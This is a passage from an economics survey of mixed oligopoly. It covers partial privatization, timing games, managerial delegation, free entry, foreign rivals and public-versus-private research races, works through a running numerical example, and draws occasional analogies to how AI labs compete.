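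The best degree of privatization also depends on what the government knows. In *Optimal Partial Privatization with Asymmetric Demand Information*, Heywood, Hu and Ye (2017) assume that only the private firm directly observes demand. They find that the best degree of privatization then often changes dramatically and is sometimes zero.

Naito (2026), in *Endogenous Market Size, Partial Privatization, and Urban Structure*, drops the assumption that the number of buyers is fixed. A public and a private manufacturer compete in the center of a city that households can join or leave. Privatization raises the price of manufactured goods and shrinks the city, so the number of buyers depends on θ. When Naito includes the effects of city size, privatization can raise or lower welfare, and in numerical examples either full nationalization or full privatization can be best. An intermediate θ is therefore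 not always best, though the examples don't show how often real markets would fall at either extreme.

### Who sets the weight in an AI company

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, but nobody sets θ by formula there or in a company that a nonprofit controls. Poyago-Theotoky points out that partial privatization is mathematically equivalent to giving a public firm's managers a contract that rewards both welfare and profit, so θ may depend as much on pay as on ownership. A lab that pays its staff largely in shares could have a high θ whatever the terms of its charter. Rivals in Matsumura's model know θ before they choose their output, but a real lab's rivals, like other outsiders, can only infer it from what the lab does. Even if they knew θ, giving weight to profit might not raise welfare, because the case for doing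 so assumes that more output from the rival is good for society. In the running example, the rival's last unit is worth 0.20 more than it costs when θ is zero. If each unit of the rival's output also carried an expected harm of more than 0.20, shifting production to the rival would lower welfare, and a lab that cared about that harm would no longer have this reason to give profit any weight.

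## Who moves first, and committing to an objective

A profit weight helps in Matsumura's model because the private rival sees it before choosing its output. Moving first would help in much the same way. Economists call the firm that chooses first the leader and the one that chooses after seeing that choice the follower. In the running example with one private rival, welfare is higher with either firm as leader than when both choose at the same time.

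| Order of moves | Public output | Private output | Price | Private profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.0600 | 0.3200 |
| Public firm leads | 0.357 | 0.214 | 0.429 | 0.0689 | 0.3214 |
| Private firm leads | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.3281 |
| First best | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0556 | 0.3333 |

A public firm that moves first produces less than it would if both firms moved at once, because its rival responds by producing more, at a lower marginal cost. Putting some weight on profit helps for the same reason.

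Welfare rises more when the private firm leads than when the public firm does, even though the private firm maximizes only profit. When both firms move at once, the private firm limits its output because each extra unit lowers the price of all its others. As leader, it knows that the public firm will make half a unit less for each unit it adds, so the price falls only half as far and it gains less by holding back. It expands from 0.200 units to 0.250. Buyers gain 0.0153, and welfare moves about three-fifths of the way from the simultaneous-move outcome to the first best, compared with a tenth when the public firm leads. *Welfare and Profit Comparison between Quantity and Price Competition* (Hirose and Matsumura, 2016) describes the leaders' motives as opposites, since a private leader tries to make the public firm less aggressive and a public leader tries to make the private firm more aggressive.

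### When firms choose the order

Early models assumed an order of moves. Later ones let the firms choose it, usually through a game that Hamilton and Slutsky proposed in 1990. *On Public Inefficiencies in a Mixed Duopoly* (Capuano and De Feo, 2009) applies this game to public firms. In the game, each firm first decides whether to produce early or late, without knowing the other's decision. If they choose different times, the late firm sees the early firm's output before choosing its own. If they choose the same time, they choose their outputs simultaneously.

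Two profit maximizers both choose to move early. In the running example, a private firm's profit drops from 0.094 to 0.085 when it follows another private firm, because the leader expands its output. But when one of the two firms is public, both prefer either sequential order to simultaneous play, as the table shows. If one firm moves early, the other does best to wait, so both orders are equilibria.

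Pal reached this result for a duopoly in 1998, assuming linear demand and constant unit costs. According to Balogh and Tasnádi, Pal also found that with several private firms there is always an equilibrium in which the private firms move first and the public firm follows. Amir and De Feo (2014), in *Endogenous timing in a mixed duopoly*, proved for much more general demand and costs that simultaneous play is never an equilibrium in a mixed duopoly. They attribute this to the fact that welfare, the public firm's objective, rises when the rival produces more, whereas a private firm's profit falls.

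A safety-motivated lab may not have that feature. Suppose each unit of the private firm's output carries an expected harm that the public firm takes into account and the private firm ignores. In the running example, both orders remain equilibria while the harm is below about 0.16 per unit. Above 0.20, a public leader would expand to crowd out its rival, and it would lose from letting the rival lead. Neither firm then wants to follow, so both move early, as two profit maximizers would. A lab that thinks its rivals are dangerous enough therefore has an ordinary competitive reason to hurry. *Endogenous Public and Private Leadership with Diverging Social and Private Marginal Costs* (Haraguchi and Matsumura, 2019) cites two earlier models of pollution in which the size of the harm also changes which firm leads.

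Where both orders are equilibria, the firms may disagree about which is better. In the running example, each would rather follow. With constant unit costs, they can agree that the private firm should lead. Suppose the price is 100 − Q and the unit cost is 20 for the public firm and 10 for the private one. A private leader can then expand without lowering the price, because the public firm cuts its output by one unit for each unit the private firm adds. The private firm ends up selling all 80 units at a price of 20. Its profit is 800, compared with 400 if it follows, and welfare is 4,000, compared with 3,350 if the public firm leads and 3,300 if they move simultaneously. The public firm produces nothing, but its readiness to sell at 20 keeps the price there. *Endogenous Timing in Mixed Duopoly with Increasing Marginal Costs* (Kiyono and Tomaru, 2010) confirms that with rising marginal costs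 either firm may prefer either role.

To choose between two equilibria, economists often ask which is risk-dominant, meaning safer for firms that are unsure what the other will do. For each equilibrium, they multiply what one firm would lose by departing from it by what the other would lose, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the running example, that is private leadership. Kawasaki, Ohkawa and Okamura, in *Endogenous timing game in a mixed duopoly with partial foreign ownership*, find that public leadership is risk-dominant instead if the private firm has a strong cost advantage. In the running example, this would require the public firm's marginal cost to rise more than about 2.1 times as steeply as its rival's.

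Matsumura's *Endogenous Role in Mixed Markets* (2003) gives a different reason to expect private leadership. It lets firms produce in both periods, and Kawasaki and colleagues report that private leadership is then the only equilibrium. The running example suggests why. A private leader commits to producing more, which it can't undo once the goods are made. A public leader tries to commit to producing less, but in the second period the price would be 0.429 and its marginal cost 0.357, so it would want to produce more. A rival that foresees this has no reason to expand. Holding back is therefore harder to commit to than expanding, unless something prevents the firm from producing more later.

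The order of moves also affects the case for privatization. De Fraja and Delbono found that a welfare-maximizing public firm can lower welfare when it faces enough private rivals, but only if all the firms choose at once. The loss disappears when the public firm leads and, in the running example, when the private firms lead. With three private leaders and a public follower, welfare is 0.3958, compared with 0.3889 when all four firms maximize profit. With ten private leaders, the public firm still raises welfare by 0.0015.

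Capuano and De Feo add that privatizing the public firm in a duopoly returns the market to simultaneous play, which gives up the gain from having a leader. With simultaneous play in the constant-cost example, a government that could eliminate the public firm's inefficiency by selling it should do so once the firm's unit cost exceeds about 15.50. If the private firm leads, the threshold is 40, because the public firm then produces nothing and its inefficiency wastes no resources.

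Haraguchi and Matsumura apply these models to Japan, where public banks led industrial lending after the war. The Koizumi cabinet of 2001 to 2006 declared that they should play a secondary role, but newly founded public institutions later took the lead. One possible explanation is that public leadership is risk-dominant if the firms' products differ enough, even though private leadership would be better for welfare (Matsumura and Ogawa, 2014). This fits the Japanese history but doesn't rule out political explanations.

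### When firms set prices

The results change if firms set prices for products that are imperfect substitutes. In *Endogenous Timing in a Mixed Duopoly*, Bárcena-Ruiz (2007) finds that both firms then want to lead and neither wants to follow, so they set prices simultaneously. The figures below use the earlier price example, with equal costs and a degree of substitution of one half.

| Order of moves | Private profit | Welfare |
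|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.109 | 0.626 |
| Public firm leads | 0.097 | 0.628 |
| Private firm leads | 0.111 | 0.611 |

Prices are strategic complements here. A private leader raises its price, knowing that the public firm will partly follow, and buyers pay more for both products. A public leader lowers its price, knowing that the private firm will partly follow, so whichever firm leads moves prices in the direction the other dislikes.

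Private leadership is thus the best order of moves for welfare in the running example and the worst in this one. Welfare is usually higher when firms compete on price than on quantity, but Hirose and Matsumura show that the reverse is true with a domestic private leader. In the example, welfare is then 0.625 when firms choose quantities and 0.611 when they choose prices. Balogh and Tasnádi find that the order of moves makes no difference when two firms with limited capacity set prices for identical goods.

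Haraguchi and Matsumura extend Bárcena-Ruiz's model to cases where the private firm's output costs society more or less than it costs the firm. Depending on the size of the gap, the firms may move simultaneously in equilibrium, only one of them may be able to lead, or either may lead. In the price example, either may lead if the private firm's output causes harm of more than about 0.27 per unit. The public firm would then like its rival to charge more and sell less, and the rival would like the public firm to charge more, so each can gain when the other leads. Harm has the opposite effect when firms choose quantities, so a prediction about AI labs would depend on whether they compete on price or quantity.

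### Committing to a rule

A public firm might do better still by committing to a rule that sets its output for each output its rival might choose. De Donder points out that both leadership outcomes are special cases of such rules. Public leadership gives the same result as the rule "make 0.357 units whatever the rival does", and private leadership gives the same result as "produce until marginal cost equals the price". Beato and Mas-Colell compared these two rules in 1984 and found that the better one depends on costs. Until then, economists had usually held that a public firm facing private rivals should depart from marginal-cost pricing.

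The public firm can do better than either of these rules by following Harris and Wiens's rule, under which it promises to make the first-best total minus whatever its rival makes. The private firm holds back output to keep the price up, and how well this works depends on the public firm's response. If the private firm makes one unit less, the price rises by 1 under the fixed-output rule, by one half under marginal-cost pricing, and not at all under Harris and Wiens's rule. In the running example, the total under their rule is two-thirds of a unit, the price stays at a third, and the private firm earns the most by making a third of a unit. Welfare reaches the first best of 0.3333.

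The public firm needs to know its rival's costs to calculate the right total, and a mistake can leave welfare lower than if it had made no promise. Suppose the rival's marginal cost rises twice as steeply as the public firm believes. A promise to fill the market up to two-thirds of a unit then gives welfare of 0.2917, compared with 0.2959 from simultaneous play without a promise. Under marginal-cost pricing, the public firm needs to know only the price and its own costs, and welfare is 0.2986 when the private firm leads.

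The rival must also believe the promise. If the rival makes only 0.250 units, the rule requires the public firm to make 0.417, but by then the public firm would prefer to make 0.375, because the last units cost more than buyers would pay for them. A private leader that expects the public firm to break the rule will make 0.250 units and earn 0.0625 instead of 0.0556. Welfare is then still 0.3281, so most of the gain remains. In simultaneous play, even marginal-cost pricing loses its advantage, because the private firm no longer expects its output to change the public firm's. Sepahvand (2002), in *Privatisation in a Regulated Market, Open to Foreign Competition*, similarly argues that a public firm forced to move simultaneously will not keep to the best pricing rule. Beato and Mas-Colell thought that a public firm's dominant position might be enough to let it impose the follower's outcome,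 a claim that Amir and De Feo call tenuous.

### Giving managers a different objective

An owner can also commit a firm by hiring a manager and choosing what to reward. Fershtman and Judd showed in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) that the owner of a profit-seeking firm can gain by rewarding sales as well as profit. In the running example with two private firms, suppose one owner tells the manager to count only two-thirds of the firm's costs. The manager makes 0.286 units instead of 0.250, and the rival cuts back to 0.238. The owner's profit rises from 0.0938 to 0.0952, the same as the firm would earn by moving first.

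The other owner can do the same. When both give their best instructions, each manager counts about 62% of costs, and each firm's profit falls to 0.0854. Both owners would be better off if neither had done this, but buyers gain enough to raise welfare from 0.3125 to 0.3236.

Barros added delegation to mixed duopoly in 1995, in a model where managers also know more than their owners. De Donder reports that White later removed this hidden information and found very similar results, which suggests that most of the effect comes from commitment. In White's model, private owners again instruct their managers to produce aggressively. If contracts can reward only profit and sales, a public owner does better without a manager, because neither measures what buyers gain.

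Private delegation against such a public firm works like private leadership. In the running example, the private owner does best by telling the manager to count only half the firm's costs, and outputs are then the same as in the table's row for a private leader. In White's model, the public firm has the higher unit cost and ends up producing nothing. Its only role is to discipline its rivals, as in the constant-cost example above.

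### An objective as a first move

Partial privatization commits a public firm in the same way, and the equivalence with moving first is exact. In the running example, a firm with profit weight θ expands until

price − marginal cost = θ × its own output.

As θ rises from 0 to 1, the firm's equilibrium output falls from 0.400 to 0.250, and the rival always gives its best response. By choosing θ, the firm therefore chooses a point on the rival's best-response curve, as a leader does. A public leader would produce 0.357 units, where the price is 0.071 above marginal cost. Dividing 0.071 by 0.357 gives 0.2, the best θ from the previous section. With that weight, the firm can move at the same time as its rival and still reach the same prices, profits and welfare as if it had moved first.

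This works only if the rival observes the public firm's objective. A rival that expects a pure welfare maximizer makes 0.200 units whatever the public firm's true θ. If θ is 0.2, the public firm then makes 0.364 units and welfare is 0.3187, below the 0.3200 it would have been with no weight on profit. Welfare is lower because the public firm produces less and the rival doesn't produce more in response.

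The objective must also be hard to reverse. Once the rival has settled on 0.214 units, the government would like the firm to drop its profit weight and expand to 0.393, which would raise welfare from 0.3214 to 0.3227. A rival that expects this won't make 0.214 units. Selling shares is harder to undo than giving an instruction, so it affects the rival more. For the same reason, a lab's ownership structure may influence its competitors more than a statement of its intentions.

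Finally, the rival has to believe that the firm will act on the objective, but it doesn't have to believe that the firm's owners share it. De Donder describes White's result that many combinations of weights on buyers' surplus and on each firm's profit lead to the same outcome, so a government that cares mainly about profits might give its firm an objective that favors buyers. An outsider therefore can't work out the owner's aims from the firm's instructions alone. The danger for the rival is that the owner can still overrule the manager and will do so when the instructions become inconvenient.

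Changing the firm's objective can also change which firm wants to move first. *Endogenous timing in a mixed oligopoly with semipublic firms* finds that simultaneous play can be an equilibrium when the state shares ownership with private investors, contrary to Pal's result for fully public firms. In the running example, simultaneous play becomes an equilibrium once θ exceeds about 0.41. Above that level, the profit the firm loses when its rival expands matters more to it than the gain to everyone else, so it would rather move early than follow.

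## Free entry and foreign rivals

The results so far take the number of private firms as given. Over a longer period, firms enter a market when they expect to cover their costs and leave when they don't, so a public firm that takes sales from its rivals also changes how many rivals it has. There is then no longer a case for making the public firm put some weight on profit. There is one again if the rivals are owned by foreigners, whose profits the government doesn't count.

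### Why too many firms may enter

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, asked whether a market attracts the right number of firms when each must pay a fixed cost to set up. They compared free entry with the choice of a planner who sets the number of firms but not how they behave after entering. A firm enters if its sales will cover its costs. But some of those sales come from existing firms, which produce less when the newcomer enters. This is the business-stealing effect. The newcomer earns as much on a stolen sale as on a new one, but society gains much less from it.

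Suppose N identical firms each make q units and earn a profit of π after paying the fixed cost. One more firm changes welfare by about

π + N × (price − marginal cost) × (change in each existing firm's output).

Entry stops when π reaches zero. If price exceeds marginal cost at that point and existing firms reduce output in response to entry, the second term is negative, so the last firms to enter have lowered welfare. If firms produced until marginal cost equaled price, the second term would be zero and free entry would bring in the number of firms that maximizes welfare.

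In the running example, let all firms be private and let each pay a fixed cost F of 0.0234.

| Firms | Output of each | Price | Profit of each | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.0366 | 0.2897 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.0182 | 0.2951 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.0072 | 0.2910 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.2813 |

Six firms enter, although four would be best. The sixth makes 0.125 units, but the other five together cut back by 0.089, so total output rises by only 0.036. That increase is worth 0.0137 to society, less than the sixth firm's fixed cost of 0.0234.

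With constant unit costs, the gap can be wider. In an example from Mankiw and Whinston, seven firms enter when three would be best, and in another case 26 enter when eight would be best. The losses are modest by comparison, at 7.8% and 3.8% respectively of the surplus the market would offer without fixed costs.

The number of firms must also be a whole number, so a market can end up with one firm too few, though never more than one too few under Mankiw and Whinston's assumptions. Even one missing firm can matter a good deal. For example, if a second firm's entry would start a price war that kept it from recovering its fixed cost, it stays out and the first firm keeps its monopoly.

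Entry can fall further short of the socially optimal level when products differ, because a newcomer can't charge buyers for all the value they get from the added variety. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extend the excess-entry result to some industries where larger firms have lower unit costs. But Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero, in *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms*, give an example where firms are not identical and too few enter despite business stealing. The problem is also difficult to measure. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, one of the first attempts, used data on advertising prices and listening in 135 American metropolitan markets, and inferred the stations' costs by assuming that entry was free.

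### Adding a public firm

Now let one firm in the running example be public and pay the same fixed cost as the others. A private firm's best output is half the price, q = p/2. It then takes in p²/2 and spends p²/8 on production, and firms keep entering until the difference just covers the fixed cost:

3p²/8 = F.

With F at 0.0234, the price is 0.25. The public firm's output does not appear in this equation. If the public firm produces more, private firms would lose money at the lower price, so fewer enter and the price returns to 0.25. Total output stays at 0.75, so each unit the public firm adds displaces one private unit. With a fixed number of rivals, the displacement was only partial.

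| Public firm maximizes | Its output | Private firms | Price | Its profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare (θ = 0) | 0.250 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.0078 | 0.2891 |
| Profit (θ = 1) | 0.125 | 5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.2813 |
| Output, while breaking even | 0.375 | 3 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.2813 |

Since buyers pay the same price in every row and private firms earn zero profit, welfare depends only on the public firm's profit. At a price of 0.25, that profit is largest at the output where marginal cost is also 0.25, which is the output a pure welfare maximizer chooses. The firm therefore earns more by maximizing welfare than by maximizing profit. A profit maximizer produces less to keep the price up, but this only makes room for another entrant.

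*Mixed Oligopoly at Free Entry Markets* (Matsumura and Kanda, 2005) shows that, with free entry, a public firm always does best by maximizing welfare. If the number of rivals were fixed at four, the best θ in the running example would be 0.5, because rivals expand when the public firm holds back. With free entry, holding back instead attracts new rivals, each of which must pay a fixed cost.

The price here is the same as in the private market and each surviving rival produces as much as before, so the public firm does not discipline its rivals. It raises welfare only by correcting some of the excess entry. It replaces two of the six private firms, which saves one fixed cost of 0.0234 but adds 0.0156 to production costs, because it produces twice as much as a private firm at a higher marginal cost. The difference, 0.0078, is its profit. A license fee would do better. At a fee of 0.01, only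 four firms would enter an all-private market, and welfare would be 0.2951. Mankiw and Whinston suggest an entry tax of this kind.

Matsumura and Kanda also find that a mixed market is better than a private one if and only if the public firm doesn't make a loss. This gives the government a simple test, since it can read a firm's accounts more easily than it can estimate welfare. The test doesn't settle whether to sell an inefficient public firm that a sale would improve. *The Relationship between Privatization and Corporate Taxation Policies* (Liu, Matsumura and Zeng, 2018) cites a model by Chen in which some privatization is best even with free entry, because it makes the firm more efficient.

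A similar test applies when each firm sells its own variety and sets its own price. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1997), in *Privatization and efficiency in a differentiated industry*, find that privatization does harm at first because every price rises. Later it brings in new firms, and buyers gain from the extra variety. If the public firm was making a loss, welfare ends up higher. Anderson and colleagues therefore advise against selling profitable public firms, and note that governments often do so.

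*Privatization and entries of foreign enterprises in a differentiated industry* (Matsumura, Matsushima and Ishibashi, 2007) shows why the public firm's profit is the right guide to whether to privatize it. In this model, as in the running example, private firms charge the same price in the long run whether or not they face a public firm. After privatization, new varieties exactly compensate buyers for losing the public firm's low price, so the gain from privatization equals the loss the public firm was making.

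The table's last row illustrates the irrelevance result in Bennett and La Manna's *Mixed oligopoly, public firm behavior, and free private entry* (2012). Their public firm produces as much as it can without running a loss, and total output, total costs and welfare are then the same as they would be without it. In the running example, the firm expands its output from 0.25 to 0.375 units, and the extra production costs cancel the whole gain of 0.0078. According to their working paper *Mixed Oligopoly and Entry* (2012), the result still holds if the public firm has somewhat higher costs than its rivals.

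Bennett and La Manna also find that a public monopoly would be better than the mixed market, but this result depends on how much it costs to produce on a large scale. In the running example, where marginal cost rises steeply, a public monopoly that broke even would produce only 0.64 units, and welfare would fall to 0.21.

One-for-one displacement is least realistic in markets with room for only a few firms. Suppose the public firm in the running example commits to 0.30 units instead of 0.25. Four private firms would then lose money, so one stays out, and the price settles at 0.28, which is higher than before the public firm expanded. Where displacement is close to one for one, a lab that slows down for safety leaves the industry's total output almost unchanged, because new entrants make up nearly all of the difference.

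### Deciding before or after firms enter

In Matsumura and Kanda's model, the government chooses the profit weight before private firms decide whether to enter. Lee, Matsumura and Sato (2017), in *A New Approach to Free Entry Markets in Mixed Oligopolies*, point out that governments often choose it after firms have entered. Japan, for example, opened its telecommunications market in 1985 and sold shares in the former monopolist, NTT, from 1986 to 2016.

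Once firms have paid their fixed costs, their number no longer depends on θ. The government then faces a fixed number of rivals, so putting some weight on profit raises welfare, and firms that foresee this enter in greater numbers. If the number of firms need not be a whole number, the government in the running example chooses θ = 0.54 and faces 4.7 private firms. Welfare is 0.2852, compared with 0.2891 if the government could have committed to θ = 0. The price is still 0.25, so buyers are no worse off, and the loss comes from the extra entry.

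Lee and colleagues prove for general demand and costs that the timing of the privatization decision affects neither consumer surplus nor each private firm's output, and that a government that decides after entry privatizes too much. They suggest a law that sets a minimum public stake. Japan has such laws, but governments can amend them. The state had to hold at least two-thirds of Japan Tobacco until 2012, when the minimum fell to one-third.

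Free entry also changes which firm should produce first. Ino and Matsumura, in *What role should public enterprises play in free-entry markets?*, find that private leadership is best and public leadership worst. A public leader limits its output, which again attracts too many rivals. In the running example, it makes the same choice as the government that sets θ after entry, and welfare is again 0.2852. Private leaders increase their output, as they do when their number is fixed. This lowers their profits, so fewer firms enter. The price falls to 0.230 and welfare rises to 0.2997, above the level under the license fee.

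### Rivals whose profits go abroad

Public firms often compete with foreign ones. Matsumura and colleagues mention that New Zealand's government set up a bank to compete with foreign-owned banks, and that Brazil's government used a public medical institution as a potential competitor when bargaining with the Swiss drug company Roche. A government that cares only about its own country's welfare doesn't count a foreign rival's profit.

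If the private firm in the mixed duopoly without fixed costs is foreign-owned, the public firm maximizes consumer surplus plus its own profit. It raises its output from 0.40 to 0.50 units, the foreign firm cuts its output from 0.20 to 0.17, and the price falls from 0.40 to 0.33. The public firm's marginal cost is now 0.50, so it loses 0.17 on its last unit. It accepts this loss because the extra output lowers the price of the 0.17 units that the country buys from the foreign firm. When the rival was domestic, its loss on those units canceled out the buyers' savings. Fjell and Pal (1996), in *A Mixed Oligopoly in the Presence of Foreign Private Firms*, likewise find a lower price and a different division of production when some rivals are foreign.

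| One foreign rival, home firm maximizes | National welfare | Foreign firm's profit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.2188 | 0.0938 | 0.3125 |
| Welfare of both countries | 0.2600 | 0.0600 | 0.3200 |
| National welfare | 0.2639 | 0.0417 | 0.3056 |

The home country gains 0.0451 when its firm is public and pursues national welfare instead of profit, compared with only 0.0075 when the rival was domestic. But the foreign firm loses 0.0521, so the two countries together would be better off with two profit maximizers.

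Even by the national standard, the public firm produces too much, because it ignores the foreign firm's reaction, which offsets a third of any change in the public firm's output. Sepahvand derives a pricing rule that takes this reaction into account. In the running example, the rule calls for 0.47 units instead of 0.50. A public leader, which sets its output before its rivals do, would follow this rule. *Public Stackelberg leadership in a mixed oligopoly with foreign firms* (2001) finds that, with both domestic and foreign rivals, a public leader always produces less than it would in simultaneous play. Its price may be above or below marginal cost, depending on how many of its rivals are domestic.

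With free entry, a public firm that tries to take profits from foreign rivals lowers national welfare. If the fixed cost is again 0.0234 and all the private firms are foreign, the public firm still makes 0.50 units, and only two foreign firms enter. The price is 0.25 and the foreign firms earn nothing, just as they would without a public firm. The public firm loses 0.0234, and national welfare is 0.2578, compared with 0.2813 if all firms maximized profit. Matsumura and colleagues find the same reversal when firms set prices. When all the rivals are foreign, privatization does more harm than usual in the short run but always raises welfare in the long run.

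They also cite Carstensen and Toubal's study of Central and Eastern Europe, in which foreign investment was higher in countries that had privatized more. That fits the model, although foreign investors may have been buying the privatized firms or responding to other reforms that came with privatization.

A profit weight can restrain the public firm. The table gives the best θ for national welfare in the running example.

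| | Domestic rivals | Foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivals, number fixed | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Free entry | 0 | 0.67 |

Foreign ownership of the rivals lowers the best degree of privatization, θ, when the number of rivals is fixed and raises it when entry is free. Poyago-Theotoky reports that a positive θ is also best in a model by Cato and Matsumura with free entry and foreign firms. We therefore need to know whose welfare counts and whether rivals can enter or leave before advising how far to privatize.

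The second condition can matter even when the number of rivals is fixed. Liu and colleagues study a duopoly where the private firm stays only if it earns a minimum profit after tax. If it would earn more than the minimum anyway, the best θ falls as foreigners own more of it. If the minimum is binding, the best θ rises with the foreign share, because the public firm competes more aggressively against a more foreign rival, which then needs more protection to stay. Taxing profits also raises the best θ, since the country keeps part of what the foreign owners earn.

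Timing is again a problem, but the government is now tempted in the opposite direction. After foreign firms have entered, the government in the running example would like to lower θ from 0.67 to make the public firm more aggressive. If foreign firms expect this, the government ends up with a θ of 0.28 and welfare of 0.2783, compared with 0.2891 if it could commit in advance. Lee and colleagues think this commitment is easier to make, because governments seldom buy back shares they have sold. One exception is France, which raised its stake in Renault from 15% to 19.4% in 2015.

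### Two countries with a public firm each

When several countries share a market, their public firms may work against each other. Corneo and Jeanne (1994), in *Oligopole mixte dans un marché commun*, model a continental market where each public firm maximizes its own country's surplus, and show that we can express its objective in terms of exports alone. In the running example, if a country's net exports are what its firms make minus what its buyers consume, its public firm expands until

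price − marginal cost = net exports.

A public firm in an exporting country stops expanding output before its marginal cost reaches the price, because the country gains from a high price. In an importing country, which gains from a low price, the public firm produces past the point where marginal cost equals the price. The single country with a foreign rival was an importer. In Corneo and Jeanne's model, unit costs are constant and the countries with a public firm are net exporters, so the price stays above cost.

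Suppose two countries with equal demand share the market of the running example, without fixed costs, and each has one public and one private firm. Neither is a net exporter, so both public firms price at marginal cost. Joint welfare is 0.3906, compared with 0.3889 if all four firms maximized profit. Now suppose both private firms belong to the first country. Its public firm makes 0.19 units to keep the price up, and the second country's public firm makes 0.31 to bring it down. The price is still 0.25, but splitting output unevenly between the public firms raises costs. Joint welfare falls to 0.3867, which is lower than if all four firms maximized profit. *Mixed Oligopoly in a Single International Market* (Dadpay and Heywood, 2006) finds that the interaction of two national public firms usually lowers welfare. Its model was partly motivated by international airlines, but rival national AI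 projects could conflict in the same way.

Chirco and Scrimitore (2023), in *Privatization in an International Mixed Oligopoly*, study two such countries where firms set prices for differentiated products. If the countries have equal numbers of private firms, each government keeps its firm public, which is also best for the two countries together. If one country has many more firms than the other and the products are close substitutes, its public firm charges more than the private firms. The higher price protects the profits of the country's private firms, so the government keeps the firm public. An authority responsible for both countries would instead privatize at least one of the two public firms.

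A state may also have a narrower goal than national welfare. *The Effect of Mixed Ownership on Competition* (2024) models a state that owns shares in two competing firms and cares only about its income from them. Each firm then gives some weight to the other's profit and competes less. In the running example, if the state owns half of each firm, the price rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and welfare falls from 0.3125 to 0.3045.

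## Research races between public and private laboratories

In the models discussed so far, firms sell a product that already exists. In a research race, they spend money to create one, and the first to succeed takes a prize, such as a patent. A private lab maximizes its expected profit, and a public lab maximizes welfare. Whether a public lab raises or lowers total research effort depends mainly on whether private labs alone would do too much or too little.

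### Why private labs can do too much research or too little

A one-shot race shows both errors. The set-up comes from *Public regulation of R&D racings*, an unfinished conference draft by Bontems and Vercammen (2006). Two labs each choose an effort x between 0 and 1, which costs x²/2 and equals the lab's chance of success. If only one lab succeeds, it wins a prize worth v. If both succeed, a coin toss decides which one gets the prize.

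A lab with effort x therefore wins with probability x(1 − y/2), where y is its rival's effort. Its expected profit is v·x(1 − y/2) − x²/2, and its best response is

x = v(1 − y/2).

Society doesn't care which lab wins, so a second success adds nothing. Let the innovation be worth r times the prize to society as a whole. One lab's extra effort then has social value only if the other lab fails, and a planner would choose

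x = rv(1 − y).

Let v be 0.5 and r be 1, so that the prize equals the whole social value of the innovation. Two private labs each choose an effort of 0.40, while the planner would choose 0.33 for each. At an effort of 0.40, raising the chance of success by one percentage point costs a lab 0.0040 and is worth 0.0040 to it, but only 0.0030 to society. The other 0.0010 is prize money that the rival would otherwise have won. This is the business-stealing effect again, but each lab takes some of its rival's chance of winning rather than its sales.

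Spillovers, the benefits to others that an innovator can't charge for, cause the opposite error, underinvestment. They raise r above 1, but r does not appear in a private lab's best response, so each still chooses 0.40. When r is 1.8, the planner would choose 0.47. The two errors cancel when r equals 2/(2 − v), which is 1.33 in this example. Private labs overinvest below that value and underinvest above it. Similarly, Poyago-Theotoky writes that firms tend to overinvest when patents or secrecy let them keep what they discover, and to underinvest when their discoveries leak to others.

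### Replacing a private lab with a public one

A public lab follows the planner's rule for its own effort, y = rv(1 − x), but it has to take the private lab's effort as given.

| | Private lab's effort | Other lab's effort | Chance of success | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 1** | | | | |
| Two private labs | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.640 | 0.1600 |
| One private, one public | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.592 | 0.1633 |
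| First best | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.1667 |
| **r = 1.8** | | | | |
| Two private labs | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.640 | 0.4160 |
| One private, one public | 0.355 | 0.581 | 0.729 | 0.4250 |
| First best | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.723 | 0.4263 |

The public lab puts in less effort when r is 1, and total effort falls, but it puts in more when r is 1.8, and total effort rises. So it raises total effort only where two private labs would put in too little, and it raises welfare in both cases.

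The private lab's best response is to cut its investment by a quarter of a unit for each unit the public lab adds, and to raise it by the same amount for each unit the public lab cuts. It earns more than in the private race when r is 1 (0.092 instead of 0.080), because it faces a weaker competitor, and less when r is 1.8 (0.063). Bontems and Vercammen's best-response formulas imply that, without pricing problems, the private firm invests less in the mixed race where private labs underinvest, although they write at one point that it would invest more.

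In both cases the two labs also divide the work unevenly, which wastes money because effort becomes more expensive as a lab does more of it. When r is 1.8, the mixed race is slightly more likely to succeed than the first best, but it costs more.

A higher prize makes the division of effort more uneven. With v at 0.9 and r at 1, the private lab's effort is 0.83 and the public lab's is 0.15, compared with 0.62 each for two private labs. Total effort is a fifth lower, but the chance of success is almost the same, at 0.857 instead of 0.856. The public lab's restraint therefore saves research money without making the innovation less likely. That is a good result if the only problem is wasted spending, but not for a lab that held back to delay the innovation.

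A government could also tax or subsidize the prize. In the example, a 20% tax when r is 1, or a 24% subsidy when r is 1.8, leads two private labs to choose exactly the first-best efforts. Bontems and Vercammen point out that a public lab without such a policy can't generally do as well, because it controls only its own effort. But the government must know r to choose between a tax and a subsidy, just as the public lab must know it to decide whether to lower or raise its effort.

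### When the rival slows down too

The best-known result about research races between public and private firms comes from Delbono and Denicolò's *Regulating Innovative Activity* (1991), a working paper whose article version appeared in 1993. They assume no spillovers and a winner who takes everything, so private firms overinvest by duplicating each other's work. If a public firm replaces one of the private firms, both competitors invest less, so the innovation arrives later on average, but welfare is higher.

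The public lab slows down here for the same reason as in the one-shot race when r is 1, but now the private lab slows down too. A private lab has the same aim and prize whether its rival is public or private, so its best response to any given effort is also the same. Since it does less when its rival does less, the two efforts must be strategic complements over that range, whereas in the one-shot race they are strategic substitutes.

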